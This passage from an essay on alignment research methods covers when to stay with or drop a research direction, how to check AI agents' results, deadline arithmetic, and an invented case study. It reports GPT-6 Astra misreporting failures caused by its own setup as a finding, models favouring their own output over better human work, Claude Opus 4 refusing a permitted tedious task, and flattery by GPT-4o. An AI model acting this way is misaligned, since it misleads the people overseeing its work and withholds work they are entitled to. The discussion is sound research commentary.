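Making trials easier to run might favour breadth, since Ines could give twenty ideas to twenty agents and pursue whichever one works. But it might also favour depth, because once agents can run the experiments, the scarce skill is working out what the results mean.

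Suppose Ines gives her agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours. If the agents succeed 46% of the time, she can expect four or five finished tasks, but she has to check all ten to find out which they are. At 20 minutes each, checking takes 200 minutes, or about 43 minutes per finished task instead of three hours. She now spends almost all her time on these tasks reading results.

Testing more ideas can make each success less trustworthy. Suppose a researcher used to test only ideas with a 20% chance of being sound. If her test passes 90% of sound ideas and 5% of unsound ones, 82% of the ideas that pass are sound. Now her agents generate 1,000 ideas, of which only ten are sound. She can expect nine of those to pass, along with about 50 unsound ones, so only 15% of the ideas that pass are sound. She needs a better test or more time to check each result.

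The agents aren't yet reliable at this part of the work. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Ines can't safely let a model check its own work.

In one experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but gave them too few tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own setup had caused them. Nanda wants researchers to rule out boring explanations like this one.

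More computing power doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using graphics processors worth thousands of dollars. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examined agents that carry out projects from idea to finished paper, likewise concluded that computing power wasn't the bottleneck. It also found that an automated reviewer couldn't be trusted by itself.

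These tests covered general machine learning and office work, so they are indirect evidence about alignment. Anthropic's agents have already beaten experienced people on at least one alignment problem.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an essay on automating alignment research, thinks AI agents' success at it will depend on how easily people can check their work. Work is easiest to automate when people can check it by seeing whether a number goes up. Much alignment research is harder to check than that but resembles ordinary science, and he is fairly optimistic about checking it with experiments or formal methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking through the arguments. Even human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

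When trials take little effort, breadth suits work where a researcher can easily recognise success, such as searching for prompts that make a model behave better. The case for depth is stronger for most interpretability and theory, because someone still has to decide what a result means or whether the question was the right one. This may not last, since agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. Carlsmith also expects that automating the more easily checked research would help with the rest, for example by producing better ways to evaluate AI-written arguments.

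### The argument from short timelines

Many alignment researchers think dangerously capable AI could arrive within a few years, which gives them another reason to work quickly. Carlsmith worries that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He therefore recommends aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and such AI could then help with that.

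A deadline makes long projects less attractive because they may finish too late and because they take the place of shorter projects that would have finished in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for new alignment research to help. A five-year project has a 33% chance of finishing in time. Someone who does ten six-month projects instead can expect to finish 5.7 of them in time. To match them, the long project would have to be worth ten short ones if there were no deadline, about 17 with this deadline, and about 75 if the yearly chance were 50%.

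Even a fairly short timeline therefore needn't rule out a long project if its question matters enough. The calculation also assumes that short projects help with the problem at all, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that most of them do. He says ordinary science is great but too slow to solve alignment, and compares researchers to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In his analogy, most current work is like drawing better naked-eye sketches of the moon. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes, and Turner's cheese vector is like mixing random substances, which might eventually lead to rocket fuel.

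Hurried researchers could produce many good sketches without addressing the hard part. But Benson-Tilsen's comparison also shows that deep investigation can achieve little before a short deadline. He thinks some approach might solve alignment within 50 years, but as far as he knows, nobody has found it. He considers it more important to stop AI capabilities research, and he thinks enhancing human intelligence is a better investment than working on alignment directly. Carlsmith also wants developers to slow down, but he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve.

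Benson-Tilsen's kind of research therefore makes most sense for someone who expects more time than the shortest forecasts allow, or who thinks even a small chance of solving the central problem is worth taking. It might also produce results sooner if AI agents become able to do most of the later work, though someone would still have to give them a well-posed question.

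## How can a researcher decide when to stay and when to stop?

Two people doing the same kind of alignment work can need opposite advice. Nanda tells researchers to follow only the advice that corrects their own fault, but he assumes that most of them already know whether they tend to get stuck or never commit.

### Advice that readers have already taken

In December 2024, Chan reviewed a post he had written two years earlier about testing ideas against reality early. He still agreed with it but said he would no longer actively recommend it. He had written it for the newcomers he was meeting in 2022. ChatGPT was a month old when the post came out, and people then thought about alignment in more conceptual terms.

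By the end of 2024, the field had turned to experiments. Measuring dangerous capabilities had become a major research area, and a newcomer could start by pasting a prompt into a chat window. People also knew that Anthropic, a central employer in the field, wanted junior researchers who could produce results quickly. Perez, Nanda and others had published much the same advice as Chan.

So the advice was still sound, but fewer readers needed it. Telling a researcher to test her ideas helps if she has been planning for three months, but if she already runs ten experiments a day, it may only strengthen a habit she overdoes. On the page that collects his posts, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Chan warns that the "law of equal and opposite advice" applies to them, meaning that some readers need to hear the reverse. Those readers may include students on MAIA's course, which emphasizes fast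 experimental loops.

Experienced researchers disagree about whether people more often drop problems too soon or stay with them too long. John Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, which he first wrote in 2017 for newcomers at OpenAI, says that switching problems too often is the more common mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks many researchers persist too long on unproductive threads. Neither counted cases, and they were observing different people eight years apart, so both may be right.

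Schulman explains that one wrong detail can make a sound machine learning idea appear not to work at all. While the researcher struggles with it, another idea looks better, mostly because she hasn't struggled with the new one yet. During his PhD, Schulman wanted a simulated robot to learn to run from scratch. Then DeepMind published striking results on Atari games with a method called Q-learning, and many people rushed to improve it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it didn't suit his robot, so he continued with a different family of methods, which led to his best-known work. This is another success story, but he stayed with his approach partly because he had looked into the alternative.

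He also suggests that researchers look back over several months to find out which fault they have. They should see many small dead ends, but most of their time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. If much of it went into half-finished projects that hadn't clearly failed, they switch too readily. The opposite fault would show up as one project that fills every week but hasn't produced a new finding in a long time. Someone in her first month has no such record, so she would do better to ask a mentor.

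### Two weeks, then an objective test

The most precise rule for when to stop is Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration, which the team calls a time-box. Every few days during those two weeks, a researcher asks what the main idea is and whether she is caught up in an unproductive tangent. When the time is up, she looks for a proxy task, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. In his talk on the team's approach, Nanda says the task should show whether she has found something both true and useful.

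A researcher can choose the task after seeing her results. Two researchers whom the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, with the base model it came from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked, going back over its work. The base model could also backtrack decently if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

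If she finds no such task, the team tells her to try another approach or project. She may extend the exploration once, again for a fixed period. The rule keeps her from spending months on absorbing work that leads nowhere.

Its main weakness is that the two-week length is arbitrary. The team accepts that some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer. Choosing the task afterwards also makes it easier to pass by luck. If a researcher tries ten tasks, and each has a 5% chance of working by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. She can guard against this by repeating the successful task on fresh data.

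The team also describes the rule in two ways. Its main instructions allow only one extension, which limits how long a researcher can continue. But in reply to the objection that this sacrifices breakthroughs, it says readers can treat two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they decide to continue instead of drifting. This looser version sets no time limit. It also accepts spending two weeks on each of several approaches to the same hard problem.

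The team often recommends that people early in their careers choose a tentative task at the start, explore for a few days, and then change the task if necessary. Someone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting should consider projects that begin with a task.

### Reviews by the week and by the year

Weekly reviews guard against slower drift, in which each day's work seems reasonable but no longer serves the project. Nanda writes down goals on three timescales: what the whole project is for (months), what the current part should achieve (weeks), and what he wants to finish next (days). In the review, he asks what progress he has made towards the goal, what took the most time, what blocked him, and what still confuses him.

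A difficult investigation may not show progress every week, though, so someone who expects progress at each review may turn to easier work that reliably provides it, as Matuschak did. The reviewer is also usually the person who wants to carry on, which may bias the decision.

Reviews can help a researcher stay with a project as well as leave it. Schulman kept a daily notebook, and every week or two he reread and condensed the entries. In doing so, he often filled in a missing piece that hadn't occurred to him at the time. He also suggests spending one day a week on something unrelated to the main project, which leaves time for new ideas without letting them take over. He hadn't tried this himself, and it would take a fifth of a researcher's working time.

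Olah recommends stepping back for a week or two every year or two, mainly for people who can no longer imagine working on anything else. Weekly reviews are poor at catching this problem because they mostly cover how the current project is going, not whether to pursue it at all. But a newcomer with a one-year grant might use it up before her first long break. She could instead take two or three days after about four months, when she knows enough to compare directions and still has time to change.

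### Quick checks and one more "why"

In April 2026, Chan published three short pieces on the advice he most often gives junior collaborators, each describing what taking the advice too far looks like. *Common research advice 2* is about writing clearly, but the other two are relevant to deciding when to stop.

*My most common advice for junior researchers* recommends quick sanity checks, such as reading a typical example and looking at basic averages. Chan has often seen agents fail because the software around them was broken, and he has worked on research in which a model's reasoning was accidentally turned off. He also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. The model called the task tedious and refused, though its reply showed that it could implement the method.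 Someone who saw only the score of zero would have concluded that it couldn't solve the puzzle.

Theorists can do the same with small examples. One hypothesis is that a network generalises better if it has settled in a broad valley, where small changes to its parameters hardly raise its error. Researchers have tried to measure the breadth with second derivatives. The second derivative is 2 for a valley shaped like x², but for x⁴ it is 12x², which is zero at the bottom and so doesn't describe how broad the valley is. A theorist who spends a minute on this calculation could avoid building on a flawed measure.

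These checks prevent researchers from chasing an error for weeks or dropping a good idea because of a bug. But they reveal only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Chan's sign that checking has gone too far is a five-minute check that has turned into a large data-processing system three hours later.

His other rule is to ask why exactly one more time than he would by default. Suppose a researcher thinks many people became attached to GPT-4o because it flattered them. Chan would ask why other flattering models didn't inspire the same attachment. Almost all the junior researchers he works with can answer the first "why", but the next one often exposes a gap in their understanding.

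He stops at a depth of about two for a blog post and three for the central ideas of a paper, because the questions multiply. If every answer raises three more questions, there are 39 to answer at a depth of three and 363 at a depth of five. He recommends choosing the questions whose answers could change the main conclusion. He also warns that a new colleague may take repeated questions as distrust. The rule prevents both shallow and endless explanations, but for somebody who already asks six times, "one more" is bad advice and only the limit of two or three is useful.

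### Why beginners get different rules

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes a researcher to find out whether they did well. It takes minutes or hours for writing, running and debugging experiments, weeks for deciding whether to continue with a direction, and months for coming up with good ideas.

This greatly affects how much practice a beginner gets. At ten experiments a day, Ines could run 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. If she decides every two weeks whether to leave a direction, she makes that decision 25 times. When she does leave, she usually doesn't find out what staying would have revealed, so she learns less from those 25 decisions than she might.

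Nanda tells beginners to start with throwaway projects of one to five days, then move to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they should drop the project unless it is going very well. He suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days. These limits suit interpretability better than research on training methods, where a single run might take more than two days.

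Beginners can't rely on enthusiasm to tell them when to make an exception. In *My research process*, Nanda says people generally become confident in their judgement long before it is any good. He judges surprising results partly by his excitement at unexpected structure, but a beginner may feel just as excited about a bug. He recommends writing down predictions and checking them later. He also suggests guessing what a mentor will say before asking, which gives a beginner feedback in an afternoon on a decision that might otherwise take months to judge.

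A mentor can also make the slow decisions for a while, as Perez often does for junior collaborators. A junior researcher without a mentor needs fixed rules more, because she has no tested judgement to rely on, whether her own or someone else's.

### Six weeks with one odd result

An invented case shows how these rules work together. Ines has returned to her original question of why her model abandons correct answers when a user replies "are you sure?" It usually abandons 40% of them. In week one, she happens to start the conversations with an easy sum, and the rate drops to 15%.

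With 200 conversations of each kind, the difference is 25 percentage points, give or take about eight, so it is unlikely to be chance. She does her sanity checks the same afternoon and finds that both sets use the same questions, the model hasn't refused anything, no reply is cut short, and a second batch gives 16%.

In week two she tests two explanations. The first is that solving one problem makes the model reason more carefully about the next. If so, a logic puzzle should work as well as a sum, but with a puzzle the rate stays at 39%. The second is that the model treats its correct sum as evidence that it is reliable. In that case, telling it the sum was wrong should remove the effect, but the rate stays at 15%.

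The failures are evidence against two explanations, but they don't cast doubt on the odd result. Steinhardt, who wants an argument before he rules out an approach, would say she has barely begun. But she is out of good ideas, and the rules now conflict.

Under the time-box, she should look for a task. An obvious one is to make the model keep correct answers while still giving up wrong ones. She tries the sum on fresh questions and finds that the model is also less likely to give up its wrong answers, so the task fails and she takes her one extension. Her weekly review favours staying, because her written goal is to explain the behaviour and nothing else has affected it this much. Her stopping rule from January was to keep the question if any change moved the rate by more than ten points, and the sum did.

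In week three, a colleague suggests that she study flattery instead. If she followed Schulman's advice, she would spend one day a week on the new idea. She finds no explanation in weeks three and four.

| Rule | End of week two | End of week four |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner's sprint | Leave, unless it is going very well | Already on another project |
| Time-box, strict version | Look for a task, then extend once | Leave |
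| Time-box, loose version | Stay if she has ideas left | Stay if she has ideas left |
| Weekly review against her goal | Stay | Stay, but change the approach |
| One day a week for new ideas | Stay for the other four days | Stay for the other four days |
| One more "why" | Stay, since she can't answer the first | Stay |
| Stepping back every year or two | Not due | Not due |

She could follow both the strict time-box and the January rule by studying the same behaviour in another way, because the time-box ends her work on the sum, while the January rule concerns the larger question. But she can't follow both the strict time-box and the rule about asking why, because the time-box requires her to drop an odd result that, by the other rule, she hasn't explained.

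Suppose she stays. In week five she rereads the conversations and notices that her sum came with the instruction "give only the answer", and that the model kept giving short answers afterwards. The logic puzzle had no such instruction, so her test had changed two things at once. She removes the sum, keeps the instruction, and gets 16%.

If she stopped there, she would report that short answers make the model firmer. She asks why once more and sees that the long answers often mention doubts, which the model returns to when the user challenges it. She edits the doubts out of the long answers, leaving them almost as long as before, and the rate falls to 18%. The doubts seem to matter much more than the length. This finding is enough for a blog post in week six. For a paper, she would follow Chan's rule and ask why a written doubt has so much influence.

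She could have found the clue in week one by spending five minutes comparing the lengths of the answers, but she didn't think of it. An outsider reading one conversation of each kind at the end of week two might also have noticed it. That outside check is part of the time-box and could have saved her three weeks, but the time-box's stopping rule, applied strictly, would have made her leave a week before she found the answer.

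The ending is invented, so it isn't evidence for staying. If there had been nothing she could find, the strict time-box would have saved two of the six weeks, and the beginner's sprint would have saved four. At the end of week four, she can't know whether there is anything she can find. But she can write down how likely she thinks she is to find the cause in another two weeks, and what she would do instead. If she leaves, she can keep her notes and watch whether anyone else explains the result. If she stays, she will know in two weeks whether she was too hopeful. After a year of such guesses, she will have some evidence about which advice she needs.
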